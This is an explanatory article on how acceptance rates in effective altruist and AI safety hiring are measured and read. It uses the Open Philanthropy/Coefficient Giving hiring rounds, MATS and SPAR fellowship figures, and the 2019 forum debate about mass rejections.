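# Application numbers and acceptance rates in effective altruist and AI safety hiring

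## What an acceptance rate measures

Since 2018, several organisations in effective altruism and AI safety have published how many people apply for their jobs and fellowships and how many they accept. The acceptance rate is often between 1% and 5%. Some readers infer that both fields now have far more good candidates than places. Others, including several employers, reply that organisations still struggle to find the people they need. This debate has gone on since at least 2019, when a rejected applicant's account of the job hunt drew wide attention. Both sides can be right, because an acceptance rate depends heavily on how many vacancies each person applies for and how widely the employer advertises.

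Effective altruism is a social movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, giving equal weight to everyone's interests. They act on their conclusions mainly through donations or their choice of career. The movement has its own careers advisers and job boards, and many members would like to work for the fairly small set of organisations that grew out of it.

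AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence. Many people in it have no tie to effective altruism, but the two share a major funder and a good number of applicants.

Four kinds of organisation publish application figures. Funders make grants and hire staff to choose them. Coefficient Giving (2025), called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has helped its founding donors give away over $4 billion and has supported AI safety since 2015. Research groups such as Rethink Priorities hire analysts. Community bodies such as the Centre for Effective Altruism support the movement. Fellowships offer temporary research or training places, usually with a mentor. A round of the MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) fellowship places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, according to *How many applicants made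 it to each stage?*, MATS's analysis of its summer 2026 intake.

### The funnel and its denominators

Applicants usually start by filling in a form. Some go on to interviews or a work test (a short task resembling the job), and a few finalists may do a work trial, spending days to months at the organisation before it decides whether to accept them. An application funnel is this series of stages with the number of people left after each. The acceptance rate is the number of people accepted divided by the number of applications. The choice of which applications to count can change the rate by a large factor.

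In 2022, the Centre for Effective Altruism published recruitment data showing how many applicants reached each stage of hiring for one job, a product manager for its website. The percentages here are calculated from those counts.

| Stage reached | People | The one hire as a share of them |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 52 | 1.9% |
| Screening interview | 28 | 3.6% |
| Trial task | 20 | 5% |
| Staff interview | 7 | 14% |
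| Work trial | 2 | 50% |

The top row is the most useful for someone deciding whether to apply. For comparing how selective two employers are, Ben West, who answered questions about the data for the Centre, thought a later stage was more informative, because a listing on an outside job board can bring in many weak applications. The rates for MATS's summer 2026 round vary in the same way, with larger numbers. MATS made 126 offers, which is 5.7% of the 2,203 people who applied, 6.3% of the 1,991 who passed the first screen, 16% of the 804 whose applications went on to mentors, and 67% of the 189 whom at least one mentor ranked.

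Counting forms started would give a wider denominator than any of these, since it would include everyone who opened the page and gave up. But even counts of submitted forms include weak applications. The Centre for Effective Altruism warned that its count included incomplete applications and others plainly below any reasonable standard. Siobhan Ball (2025), in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, described applying for one role that drew more than 1,200 people; a reply asserted that over 800 of those applications were nonsense or nearly so. If that is right, excluding them triples the role's acceptance rate, however many people the employer hired. The same discount can't be applied to every applicant pool, though. MATS's first screen, in which a language model removed people who clearly fell short of a minimum, took out fewer than one applicant in ten.

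The top of the fraction needs watching as well. MATS's 5.7% counts offers, and some people turn offers down. The Centre compared its product manager round with figures from a recruiting platform for technology companies, which showed 4% of applicants hired. A commenter pointed out that the same companies had made offers to about 8%. The Centre had made one offer and hired one person, so the gap between the two was about twofold on hires and fourfold on offers. (An organisation with several vacancies has a further choice, between pooling all its applications and averaging the rates of its separate rounds.)

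### Applications and people

Most job seekers apply for more than one job. Suppose 1,000 job seekers each apply to ten of 50 organisations, and each organisation has one vacancy. That makes 10,000 applications, or 200 for each vacancy, and 50 hires. Each employer would correctly report an acceptance rate of 0.5%, but 5% of the job seekers would be hired. The employers would send 9,950 rejections, but only 950 people would not get a job.

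A commenter on the Centre's data gave a similar example with smaller numbers. If 50 people with a certain skill all apply for the same five jobs, each job's acceptance rate is 2% and 10% of the people are hired, leaving 90% without the job they wanted. The commenter argued that in the wider economy, the same 50 people could apply for 50 jobs and all find one. The share of people hired is therefore a better guide to a job seeker's prospects than each job's acceptance rate, though it can also be very low.

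Some applicants do apply for dozens of roles. Siobhan Ball had applied for about 25 in part of one year, and another person in the same thread had applied, without success, for almost 50 positions at 30 organisations over two years. Together they add about 75 applications to employers' totals. *Thank You For Your Time* (Julia Michaels, 2024), a survey of 91 job seekers in effective altruism, estimates that roughly 47 to 124 people are rejected for every open role. Multiplying that estimate by the number of roles would not give the total number of people rejected, because it would count the same people repeatedly.

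Fellowships have the same overlap. yeedrag (2025) reports in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* spending 22 hours on a single MATS application and getting no offer. yeedrag still thought the general part was worth polishing, because most fellowships ask similar questions and the answers can be copied from one form to the next. A person who does this is counted once in each programme's total. MATS removed duplicates from its own count (seven people had two entries), but that count still includes people who also applied elsewhere. Categories overlap even within one round. MATS applicants could choose several research tracks, so the five track totals add up to 3,465 for 2,203 people.

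SPAR, a fellowship in which people apply to individual mentors' projects and each mentor decides separately, has published acceptance rates per person by number of applications sent. According to its *Advice for applying*, 13% of those who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. If we take the middle of each band and treat the applications as independent, the chance per application was about 9% for people who sent one or two and about 5% for people who sent six to ten. By this estimate, people who sent more applications were more likely to get a place even though each application was less likely to succeed. The groups may also have differed in ability, so the figures do not prove that sending more applications would have helped any particular person. The most popular project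 drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five, so an average rate for the programme describes neither project.

### Low rates with and without a surplus

Counting people instead of applications removes one distortion, but it does not show how many of those people could have done the job. Working that out requires knowing the hiring bar, the level of expected performance below which an organisation would rather leave a post empty. There is an applicant surplus when more applicants meet the bar than there are places.

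In a second invented case, an employer with ten posts receives one application from each of a thousand people and recognises everyone who clears the bar. If 5% clear it, the employer hires ten of the 50 suitable people and rejects 40 who would have done well, so the acceptance rate is 1%. If only 0.5% clear it, the employer hires all five suitable people and leaves five posts empty. The acceptance rate is then 0.5%, which makes the employer look twice as selective even though it has too few suitable applicants.

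The general rule is short. Write N for the number of applications, P for the number of posts and q for the share of applicants who clear the bar. Hires cannot exceed the posts or the suitable people, whichever is fewer, so

acceptance rate = min(P, qN) / N.

With 1,000 applications (N) and 10 posts (P), the acceptance rate is 1% whenever the share of suitable applicants (q) is at least 1%. An employer with exactly ten suitable applicants, and so no surplus, reports the same rate as one with 900. If the employer fills every post, the rate depends only on the number of posts and the number of applications, not on the quality of the applicants.

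The number of applications can change even when the hiring standard doesn't. The Centre for Effective Altruism later opened another product manager job, which was listed on outside job boards and drew 113 applicants, compared with 52 for the earlier one. With one hire from each round, the acceptance rate would have fallen from 1.9% to 0.9%. West thought the hiring bar had hardly changed, and that the person hired in the first round would have been a top candidate in the second. A shorter application form might well have a similar effect. Pivotal, an AI safety fellowship that puts its acceptance rate at around 3%, has shortened its main form so that it takes most people under an hour. If that attracts more applicants for the same number of places, the rate will fall without Pivotal raising its standard.

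Joel Spolsky, who ran a software company, took the point further in a 2005 essay on his blog, Joel on Software. He imagined a million programmers, of whom the worst 199 apply for every job and never get one, while everybody else is hired at the first attempt. Each vacancy then draws 200 applications, from those 199 and the one person who gets hired. Every employer believes it hires the top 0.5% of programmers, when in fact it hires from the top 99.98%. Spolsky admitted to exaggerating, and there is no evidence that applicants in effective altruism resemble his 199. But an acceptance rate still describes only the people who applied, and the people an employer most wants may not be among them.

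West reported something similar from the product manager round. People who seemed a good fit often declined to apply when he approached them, so they never entered the data. Some well-connected contacts would not pass on the advertisement because they thought the product managers they knew were so unlikely to want the job. None of the finalists had held the title of product manager. The round therefore lacked experienced candidates even though its acceptance rate was below 2%. Other commenters still thought the data showed that jobs at the Centre were hard to get. They were surely right, but that does not mean the Centre had strong candidates to spare.

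The people who judged the applications can give better evidence of a surplus. SPAR says its mentors often have more strong applicants than places, but doesn't say how many more. MATS had 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, a number that helps measure the surplus if mentors ranked only people they would have been content to take.

### Unmet demand

Unmet demand is useful work left undone because no suitable person is available or because no organisation has created a post for it. When no suitable person is available, a vacancy may stay empty, or the employer may hire someone weaker than it hoped for, so that part of the work goes undone or is done badly.

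The UK government's *Employer Skills Survey 2024 UK report*, based on interviews with 22,712 employers, counts a vacancy as hard to fill if the employer describes it that way, and as a skill-shortage vacancy if the reason is that applicants lack the skills, experience or qualifications. In 2024, 37% of all vacancies were hard to fill and 27% were skill-shortage vacancies. Employers blamed a low number of applicants for 32% of the hard-to-fill vacancies, a problem that a count of applications would show. They blamed the quality of applicants for 53%, and many of those vacancies could still have had plenty of applications. The skill-shortage figure leaves out vacancies that attracted no applicants, and it may include some for which people with the right skills exist but dislike the pay or conditions.

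In effective altruism, signs that jobs go unfilled come from sources other than application totals. One of Julia Michaels's interviewees said of a job advertised a second time: "Hundreds of people apply, and then it's re-posted again. What was the problem?" A recruiter in animal advocacy, replying to Siobhan Ball, gave figures for 3,000 jobs published between 2021 and 2024. Employers had reposted 18% of the roles that the recruiter's organisation classed as high-impact and 2.5% of the rest. Reposting suggests a failed search but doesn't prove one, because an employer may also repost a job when the new hire leaves or when it wants a second person. Figures for each stage of hiring, from applications to hires, are more useful, provided they also include the number of openings.

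Application numbers and acceptance rates can be the same whether a job goes to an excellent candidate or to a weaker one than the employer wanted. The nearest official measure of the difference is the skills gap, meaning staff who are not fully proficient at their jobs. The UK government put it at 4% of employees in 2024, but that figure covers all staff, not just new hires. A survey of leading figures in effective altruism, cited in the replies to Siobhan Ball, asked how much more valuable the first-choice candidate is than the second. The median answer was $50,000 for a junior post and $225,000 for a senior one. Ball objected that only seven people had answered, and another commenter doubted that hiring rounds are reliable enough to tell the best candidate from the runner-up. If the gap is even a fraction of that size, though, an organisation can lose a good deal by missing its first choice.

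Application numbers and acceptance rates don't cover work that has no post, because nobody can apply for it. A member of the job board team at 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, had this in mind when replying to Ball that the problems are talent-constrained even if the movement is not. A field is talent-constrained if it would gain more from additional suitable people than from additional money. Another reply held that the movement lacks the funds to employ everyone who is interested, which would make money the constraint. The two replies call for different remedies, and application counts don't show which is right. Missing posts also lower the published rates, because the people who would have filled them apply for existing vacancies instead. If someone had funded another 50 posts in the invented market of 1,000 job seekers, the same 10,000 applications would have been spread over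 100 vacancies, and with every post filled, the success rate per application would have doubled to 1%.

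## Open Philanthropy's 2018 research analyst round

In February 2018, Open Philanthropy advertised for "generalist" research analysts to investigate possible grants and help decide which causes to fund. By December it had hired five. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended well over $100 million in grants that year, for causes including criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and the risks of advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that the recruitment was a full-year effort.

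Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the round, described it in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (March 2019). He thought the applicants were strong, but he was much less happy with Open Philanthropy's ability to tell which of them could do the job and to put them to work. If he was right, an employer can turn down most of its applicants for reasons that have little to do with their quality.

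### From résumé to job offer

Applicants first sent in a résumé. The advertisement had also included a two-question timed test, but while the round was still open, Open Philanthropy removed it from the page and kept it for people who had passed a first screen. A staff member explained in *Hi, I'm Holden Karnofsky. AMA about jobs at Open Philanthropy* (2018), an online question-and-answer session, that the organisation wanted to make applying easier. The change presumably brought in some people who would not otherwise have applied.

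Applicants then did three paid, remote work tests and an interview. One applicant, in a forum comment on *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019), said the whole process up to the second interview took 18 to 22 hours and paid $1,100. The last stage was a three-month in-person trial. Open Philanthropy gave trialists a salary, health insurance and help with moving, plus three months' severance if it didn't offer them a job. Nearly all of them spent part of the trial assessing the likely impact of its farm animal welfare programme, and each also did at least one project closer to their own specialism.

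The counts below are Muehlhauser's, and the percentages follow from them.

| Group | People | Share of the group before |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong résumé, apparently committed to the mission | more than 100 | unknown |
| Best results on the work tests | 58 | unknown |
| Invited to the trial | 17 | 29% |
| Took part in the trial | 12 | 71% |
| Hired after the trial | 4 | 33% |
| Hired without a trial | 1 | – |

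The five hires were 8.6% of the 58 and less than 5% of the hundred or so people with very strong résumés. Muehlhauser does not say that the 58 all came from that larger group, and quite possibly they didn't. Anya Hunt, later the organisation's recruiting manager, said in *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2021) that impressive résumés did "a surprisingly bad job" of predicting work test results.

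Neither Muehlhauser nor Karnofsky says how many people applied, so nobody outside the organisation can calculate the round's acceptance rate. The applicant who reported the 18 to 22 hours wrote of "many hundreds" of applicants, but this was an impression rather than a count.

Muehlhauser's report that fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew allows a rough check on the total. Of the 17 people invited to the trial, 12 took part and at most one got a job without it, so at least four did neither. If those four explicitly withdrew, more than 400 people must have applied. But they may have dropped out in a way Muehlhauser did not count as withdrawing, in which case the total can't be inferred this way. Five hires from 400 applications would be a rate of 1.25%, and five from 1,000 would be 0.5%.

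### Why a strong pool produced five hires

Muehlhauser suspected that several of the people he turned down could excel at Open Philanthropy one day. The first reason he gave for rejecting them was that much of the work was new to the organisation. It wanted analysts to judge how well its past grants had turned out and to examine the main assumptions behind its choice of causes. Staff were still working out what those jobs should involve, and could not describe them precisely or show a newcomer a finished example.

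The trial was harder to run because trialists lacked guides on what managers expected and on basic methods, such as how to estimate a grant's impact. Many were unsure how Open Philanthropy would judge them, and they found the programme more stressful than its organisers had foreseen. Muehlhauser thought a full set of training materials and examples could take years to write.

Some of the work tests came from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over several years and knew what a good answer looked like. Muehlhauser considered these fairer and more reliable, but less similar to the work an analyst would do. Open Philanthropy wrote another test, which simulated the evaluation of a possible grant. It was closer to the job, and he thought it gave some evidence of a person's fit, but it may also have favoured people who already knew certain ideas. He had foreseen this problem but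 didn't have time to develop a better test.

Even a well-chosen task can mislead if people spend very different amounts of time on it. The instructions for one test, which involved writing up notes of a conversation, said that people had usually taken two to eight hours, but set no limit, unlike those for the other two tests. An applicant in the 2019 thread had spent 16 hours on it and knew three others who had spent 8, 16 and 24, so a grader could have been comparing 8 hours of work with 24. Muehlhauser replied that leaving out the limit was an oversight and that he had now added one.

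Even after the tests and an interview, in most cases Open Philanthropy did not have a good idea of who would suit the job until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser doubted that it could get the time much below four to six weeks, even with improvements. Trialing twelve people for three months meant 36 months of paid work, or nine months for each of the four people hired that way. Giving the 58 best performers the same trial would have taken 174 months of paid work, not counting staff time for supervision and assessment. Open Philanthropy planned no trial on that scale for 2019.

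The 2018 round suggests that hiring is limited by how many people an employer can assess and train at once, and not only by the number of posts and suitable people. Muehlhauser does not say how many posts there were, so it isn't clear whether the five hires filled them all.

Whether the round had a surplus of applicants depends on the hiring bar. Muehlhauser wanted people who could contribute almost immediately, and by that standard five may have been nearly all he could find. If the bar is doing the job well after a few months of good training, there were probably many more suitable people than places. People can therefore cite the round as evidence either that effective altruism has plenty of talent or that its organisations struggle to hire.

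### False negatives

In the 2019 thread, which began with an applicant's account of applying for 20 positions without getting an offer, Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy's process "probably has a high false negative rate". By false negatives he meant rejected applicants who would have done the job well, including those who would have been a strong fit after three months of training.

He said that when someone did very well on the third-stage test, the hiring team thought there was a decent chance the person would suit the job. When someone did moderately or badly, the team often had no idea whether they would, because a good candidate could do poorly for many reasons. Finding out which reason applied would have taken more time than either side could spare.

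Lowering the pass mark does not solve this. Suppose 100 people take a test and 20 of them would do the job well. With a high pass mark, ten people pass, eight of them good, so the employer rejects 12 of the 20 it would have wanted. If it lowers the mark so that 40 people pass, 14 of them good, it gains six good candidates but also 24 more poor ones. It can't yet tell which are which, so it must either give all 40 a long trial or hire some people who will struggle.

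A better test would reduce both errors, and Open Philanthropy was paying people to try out new versions of its tests. Muehlhauser said designing one was harder than it looked for such loosely defined jobs. In the meantime, he had to choose which error to risk. Hunt, one of his successors in recruiting, said in 2021 that it was generally better to lose someone who might have been a fit than to hire without the right information. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026) similarly accepts that the organization will sometimes lose people who can't spare the time for its tests.

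This preference makes sense for an employer if a bad hire would do it a lot of harm. It also means that a rejection is weak evidence about the person rejected. It is hard to say how weak, because Muehlhauser estimated the false negative rate by judgement and didn't put a number on it. To measure it, someone would have to hire a sample of rejected applicants, or at least follow their later careers. Open Philanthropy offered to introduce some of its strongest rejected applicants to other employers, but when Muehlhauser wrote, it was too early to know how many had found jobs that way.

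### Who applied and who stayed away

Open Philanthropy advertised the positions through a podcast, social media, emails to university departments and personal messages to people it thought promising. Muehlhauser then looked at how the best performers had come to apply.

Of the 58 applicants with the best work test results, 90% had heard of the job through several sources in the organisation's existing networks, and none had come through "cold" outreach to strangers. He also judged that about 15 of the 58 (26%) "plausibly" would not have applied if Open Philanthropy had not encouraged them. He judged the same of seven of the 17 people invited to the trial (41%) and three of the five hires (60%).

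"Plausibly" is a low bar here, because Muehlhauser counted anyone he thought had at least a 25% chance of not applying without encouragement. If the chance were exactly 25% for each of those 15 people, we would expect about four of them not to have applied without it. The chance of losing at least one of the three hires would have been 58%, if their decisions were independent. The rise from stage to stage is also based on a handful of people, and may show only that staff were good at guessing whom to encourage.

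Still, the figures suggest that some strong people did not apply. Staff can only encourage people they know of or go looking for, so if several of the best candidates needed encouragement, there were probably others just as good whom nobody encouraged. Muehlhauser said in the forum thread that some recent hires had told Open Philanthropy they would probably not have applied unprompted. A colleague of his had also heard people wonder whether to apply, since they did not want to waste an organisation's time. Muehlhauser answered that applications did not waste Open Philanthropy's time, because it could reject a larger fraction of applicants at each stage if too many applied.

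The absence of anyone from cold outreach is harder to interpret. Perhaps few strangers had the right abilities, or those who did ignored the messages. Hunt later gave the example of new economics PhDs from top universities, who rarely consider jobs outside academia and mostly had not heard of Open Philanthropy. But the organisation's test may also have rewarded familiarity with particular ideas, which people already in its networks were more likely to have. Open Philanthropy graded the test blind, but hiding candidates' names would not remove that advantage. The test could therefore account for some of the 90%.

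Visa requirements also ruled out some applicants. About 40% of all applicants, and 30% of the 58, said they would need a visa to work in the United States, and Open Philanthropy found visas fairly difficult to get in 2018. Applicants who meet the hiring standard but cannot legally take the job add to the application count without easing a shortage. Muehlhauser reported substantial progress on the visa problem by the following year.

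### Later rounds at the same funder

Open Philanthropy never published comparable counts for the rounds that immediately followed. Karnofsky reported that it was already hiring more analysts in early 2019 but had not advertised the posts publicly. A private round has no open pool of applicants, so its acceptance rate would not be comparable with that of an open round.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy advertised over 20 posts in its work on global catastrophic risks, such as pandemics or advanced AI, that could do enormous harm worldwide (Open Philanthropy, 2023). It had nearly doubled its staff the year before and had added more than 30 people since. People could apply for any number of the posts with one form. Partway through the round, staff gave the totals so far in Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), another question-and-answer session. The technical AI safety team had 53 applicants across all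 its posts, and AI governance had about twice as many.

Those numbers are small for one of the field's best-known employers, but they are not final. The deadline was 9 November according to the session and 27 November according to Open Philanthropy's newsletter, and staff expected many people to apply at the last moment.

One questioner assumed that the jobs would be extremely competitive and the best applicants very similar, so any one hire would make little difference. Eli Rose, who worked on the capacity building team, disagreed. He said that in the team's earlier rounds, it had often seemed that Open Philanthropy would have hired no one if the top one to three candidates had been unavailable. Some rounds had ended with no hire. A colleague who had run about four rounds had a similar impression.

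Rose's experience is evidence against a surplus of applicants, at least at the bar Open Philanthropy was using, which he suspected was somewhat too high. Muehlhauser's point about false negatives also suggests that some of the missing runners-up may have been among the rejected applicants, if the test could not distinguish a poor candidate from a good one who had a bad day.

The 2023 session also includes a clear example of a team that needed more staff but had no open positions. Muehlhauser, who by then led AI governance grantmaking, had held off recruiting for several years because the team's strategy kept changing and he did not want to hire people into jobs that might disappear. He came to see this as a mistake and wished he had started growing the team by 2021 at the latest. When he did start hiring, he used private rounds at first.

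Two years later, the technical AI safety team still found it hard to recruit. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker there, wrote *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) to attract applicants for a round that closed on 1 December. When the organisation offered Mendel the job a little over a year earlier, no other candidate was still being considered. The team wanted three or four more people and was not sure that enough applicants would meet its bar.

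Mendel thought the main reason was that fewer people applied than outsiders might expect. The job suits someone who could succeed as a researcher, and most such people would rather do research. Some strong researchers who did apply lacked other skills that a grantmaker needs. Pay may also have contributed. In the 2023 session, Rose had said that Open Philanthropy could not match AI companies' salaries, and another staff member said that it set pay mainly by comparison with other large foundations. The shortage might be smaller if the foundation paid as much as an AI company. Mendel expected to lower the hiring bar slightly, but feared that lowering it much further would harm the organisation in the long run, and admitted that this might be the wrong trade-off.

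Coefficient Giving's funding had grown a great deal by 2025, when it directed over $1 billion across all its causes. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a comparison of funders, lists 70 full-time-equivalent staff for Coefficient Giving's AI safety work. In spring 2026, it advertised ten or more posts for grantmakers and senior generalists to help allocate about $1 billion that year to AI safety and catastrophic biological risks. "Our biggest bottleneck is people, not funding," it wrote. It also reports reviewing more than 2,500 expressions of interest within a year. These come from people who want to be kept in mind, so adding them to the applications for particular jobs would make its acceptance rate look far lower than it is.

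The 2026 advertisement does not give the number of applicants, but *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), which Muehlhauser wrote under the name lukeprog, provides some indirect evidence. The organisation had extended the deadline by a week because too few people had applied, and it routinely hired fewer people per round than it had planned. Julian Hazell, who had just left the AI governance team, described the consequences in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026). He had regularly seen proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund get rejected, or wait too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them. He called the hiring rounds "very competitive" but wished that more people who knew AI safety well had applied.

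When they wrote, all three were either recruiting or urging readers to become grantmakers, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. But an employer with plenty of people it wants to hire has little reason to extend a deadline or leave planned posts empty. On this evidence, the funder had unmet demand for staff in 2026.

A commenter under Muehlhauser's post objected that organisations plead for people, thousands of very smart ones put a lot of effort into applying, and the organisation then decides that it wants none of them. The commenter noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety, takes on temporary grantmakers for a month or two and gives out millions of dollars on their advice, and asked why, if that works, Coefficient Giving should find suitable people so scarce. Muehlhauser replied that the new staff would probably spend most of their time developing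 strategy and finding founders for projects that did not yet exist, which takes far more time and background knowledge than judging applications as they arrive.

He also disagreed that every post needed years of experience. Four members of his team had joined straight from university or around the time of graduate school, and had directed large sums within 18 months. But the organisation could hire only a limited number of people so early in their careers before it needed more experienced managers to supervise them. It had faced a similar limit with its trialists in 2018. Another commenter added that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

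## The 2019 discussion of mass rejections

*After one year of applying for EA jobs* appeared on the effective altruism movement's online forum in February 2019, under the pseudonym EA applicant. The writer, who had studied medicine in Germany, had applied for 20 positions over a year, including Open Philanthropy's analyst job, without getting an offer. A commenter counted 100 votes for the post, compared with 75 for the next most voted-on post in the forum's history. Three years later, an employer wrote that people still brought it up when they talked about hiring.

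Many readers had heard for years that the movement was short of talent, and they wanted to know how that could be true if employers were rejecting people like this. By May 2019, other writers had offered several explanations. Most fit the rejections fairly well, so it is hard to choose between them on that evidence.

### Twenty applications

EA applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers as a student. The 20 applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work. The hours listed for them add up to 298, with travel time counted at half. Including the time spent looking for vacancies, choosing between them and researching visas would roughly double the total. EA applicant received payment for only four of the 20 application processes.

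| Position | How far it went | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Research scholar, Future of Humanity Institute | Second work test, then rejection | 50 |
| Early-career biosecurity grant, Open Philanthropy | No grant | 40 |
| Chief of staff to the philosopher Will MacAskill | Two-day work trial, no offer | 32 |
| Head of research operations, Global Priorities Institute | In-person work trial, no offer | 32 |
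| Research analyst, Open Philanthropy | Work test, then rejection | 22 |
| Programme manager, BERI (a charity working on existential risk) | Author withdrew before the final work test | 15 |
| Research analyst, Center for Health Security | Interview, but the employer hired nobody | 10 |
| Researcher, Nuclear Threat Initiative | No reply | 1 |

The author abandoned three of the 20 applications, one because of visa problems and two just before the final stage. Of the other 17, one was for a grant, and two were unsolicited approaches to employers that may have had no vacancy. One of those employers interviewed the author and then hired nobody, and the other never answered. That leaves 14 jobs or research places that the author may have lost to someone else.

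EA applicant reached the last stage, or apparently the last stage, in five of those 14. Employers who gave feedback at that stage usually said that EA applicant would have passed the hiring bar but that another candidate was better. If they meant it, each of those rounds turned down at least one person who was good enough to hire. But employers have reasons to be kind in a rejection, and nobody else saw their assessments.

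Getting that far took a lot of time, with four applications accounting for more than half of the 298 hours. One commenter pointed out that strong applicants get through the early filters and so spend the most time on jobs that go to somebody else.

The author cautioned that this was one person's experience, and that all the positions were in movement building, grantmaking or longtermist work (aimed at improving the far future), with none in global health or animal welfare. The author also thought that people with experience outside research and hospitals might find it easier to get hired.

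EA applicant knew several people with excellent degrees and impressive activities outside their studies who had each applied for at least five positions and got none. Another commenter had made more than 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months and said this had worsened their depression and anxiety. Muehlhauser suspected that the post's author was something of an outlier, and another reader remarked that anyone who writes such a post probably is. People with similar stories were more likely to join the discussion, so we can't judge from it how common such experiences were. Five years later, *Thank You For Your Time* still described the evidence on job seekers' experiences as mostly anecdotal.

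### Why the author expected an offer

EA applicant did not think that jobs at effective altruist organisations, with a few exceptions such as the Open Philanthropy post, were clearly more valuable than working in biosecurity or taking a master's degree in machine learning. But those alternatives required finding openings in an unfamiliar field or studying for years first. EA applicant expected a job in effective altruism to be easy to get, and later called this belief "quite crucial" to the decision to keep applying.

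Talk of a talent shortage had partly shaped EA applicant's expectations. After going to several effective altruism conferences, speaking to dozens of people and reading most of the advice from 80,000 Hours, the author thought employers were desperate for staff. The author accepted the blame for this impression but thought it was an easy one to get.

Some employers also sent personalised invitations to apply. EA applicant took the first ones to mean they were halfway to a job, but later considered them very weak evidence at best. A friend had made the same mistake, announcing something "really close" to a job offer that turned out to be a well-written invitation, which EA applicant had also received. Muehlhauser replied that nearly all of Open Philanthropy's invitations were only lightly personalised, and that its hiring committee was now discussing the problem. EA applicant suggested that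 employers say how many invitations they had sent and how many people had applied last time.

Advisers were too optimistic as well. More than one encouraged EA applicant to apply for chief operating officer of Open Philanthropy, a job that went to the person who had run operations for Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. People at other organisations, some of them senior, were surprised by the rejections, and roughly half of the employers said the strength of the field surprised them. Muehlhauser thought that over the previous couple of years jobs at the leading organisations had become much harder to get, and that many people, partly including himself, had only just noticed. The advisers may therefore have been relying on an outdated view of the job market.

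Max Daniel, another commenter, suspected that the advice had a subtler effect, because most advisers agreed that a job at a leading effective altruist organisation would be excellent for someone who suited it but disagreed about almost everything else, such as a doctorate in machine learning or a career in cybersecurity. That left the job as the one option nobody had warned against. EA applicant could check this, having asked ten well-informed people to rank the same list of options. Six put the Open Philanthropy job first, but with that option removed, their votes split almost evenly between management at an effective altruist organisation, biosecurity and machine learning. The consensus in this case covered one unusually attractive job and did not extend to the movement's employers in general.

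In March, *The career and the community* (2019) made the broader claim that social dynamics were pushing new graduates towards effective altruist organisations, and that the movement should counteract this pressure. If so, application numbers partly reflect how much people in the movement admire these jobs, and would change with that admiration even if the number of capable people did not.

### Figures from other employers and applicants

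A commenter broke down hiring at Charity Science, another employer in the movement, by percentage of applicants. The figures below are converted to numbers per 40 applicants.

| Last stage reached | People | Hours spent by each |
|---|---|---|
| CV and cover letter | 20 | 3 |
| First interview | 8 | 5 |
| First test task | 6 | 10 |
| Second interview | 2 | 12 |
| Second test task | 2 | 17 |
| Two-month paid trial, no job | 1 | 337 |
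| Hired | 1 | – |

The acceptance rate was 2.5%. The hours are estimates. The first figure was originally one hour, based on asking about four successful applicants, but it was raised after other readers objected that this was far too low. By these estimates, 40 applicants spend a total of about 250 hours before the trial begins, or a little over six working weeks per hire, though half of them spend only three hours each.

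The Effective Altruism Foundation, which is separate from the Centre for Effective Altruism, had published an account of its hiring round. According to a commenter's summary in the thread, it had 68 applicants, gave about a quarter of them a work test and invited about a quarter of those to a trial, which makes four people, or 6% of applicants. The summary doesn't include the number hired. Charity Science sent 5% of its applicants to a trial, so the two employers were about equally selective up to that point.

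Rates like these make a long run of failures unsurprising. If each application has a 2.5% chance of success and the results are independent, someone who applies for 14 jobs has a 70% chance of getting none of them. Even a much stronger candidate, with a 10% chance each time, would get none 23% of the time. EA applicant's record is therefore weak evidence about their ability, although independence is a strong assumption, since employers may all dislike the same thing about a person.

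Some people in the thread had done better. One had spent about 101 hours on seven applications in 2018 and received three offers: a six-week internship, a place at a short AI safety camp, and a place on the Future of Humanity Institute programme that EA applicant had spent 50 hours applying to. Three other applications were rejected, and the person withdrew the remaining one.

Aaron Gertler, whose name appears in another copy of *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, had applied for about ten roles and spent about 70 hours on interviews and tests. Gertler also did a 60-hour paid trial at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which led to a job. The Centre had about as many openings as people on trial. An AI research centre also offered Gertler a communications and assistant role without a trial, and Gertler thought the role had very few candidates. Competition evidently could vary a great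 deal between jobs in the same small field.

Hiring was slow for employers too. One employer had filled about 20 jobs outside effective altruism, spending a couple of weeks and 20 to 40 hours on each, but a single role within it took eight months and hundreds of hours. The role had no close equivalent elsewhere, and the employer feared that firing a bad hire could harm the organisation's reputation in a community where everyone seemed to know everyone. The offers eventually went to two candidates who had made a strong impression very early on. The employer planned to move much faster next time and rely more on the probation period.

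Several people doubted that this was unique to effective altruism. One wrote that people with science doctorates often spend months looking for work and send dozens of applications, and that academics who apply for 50 or more professorships easily spend over 100 hours on them. Gertler said that a hedge fund's hiring process had taken about as long as Open Philanthropy's and paid nothing. Others had seen quicker hiring. A former teacher thought four to eight hours was normal for a professional job, and a manager at the technology company Wave said that its engineering candidates spent under ten hours in total and that most rejections came before the fifth hour.

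The comparison with academia makes EA applicant's year of job applications look less unusual, but it isn't evidence against a surplus of qualified applicants. Academics apply for many professorships in large part because far more qualified people want one than can have one.

### Talent in general or particular skills

An 80,000 Hours staff member called Howie, speaking personally, said in the thread that the term "talent gaps" had caused a lot of confusion and that the organisation was partly at fault. It had published a clarification in November 2018, explaining that for most of the problems it considered most pressing, the main constraint was a lack of people with very specific skills, not a lack of talent in general.

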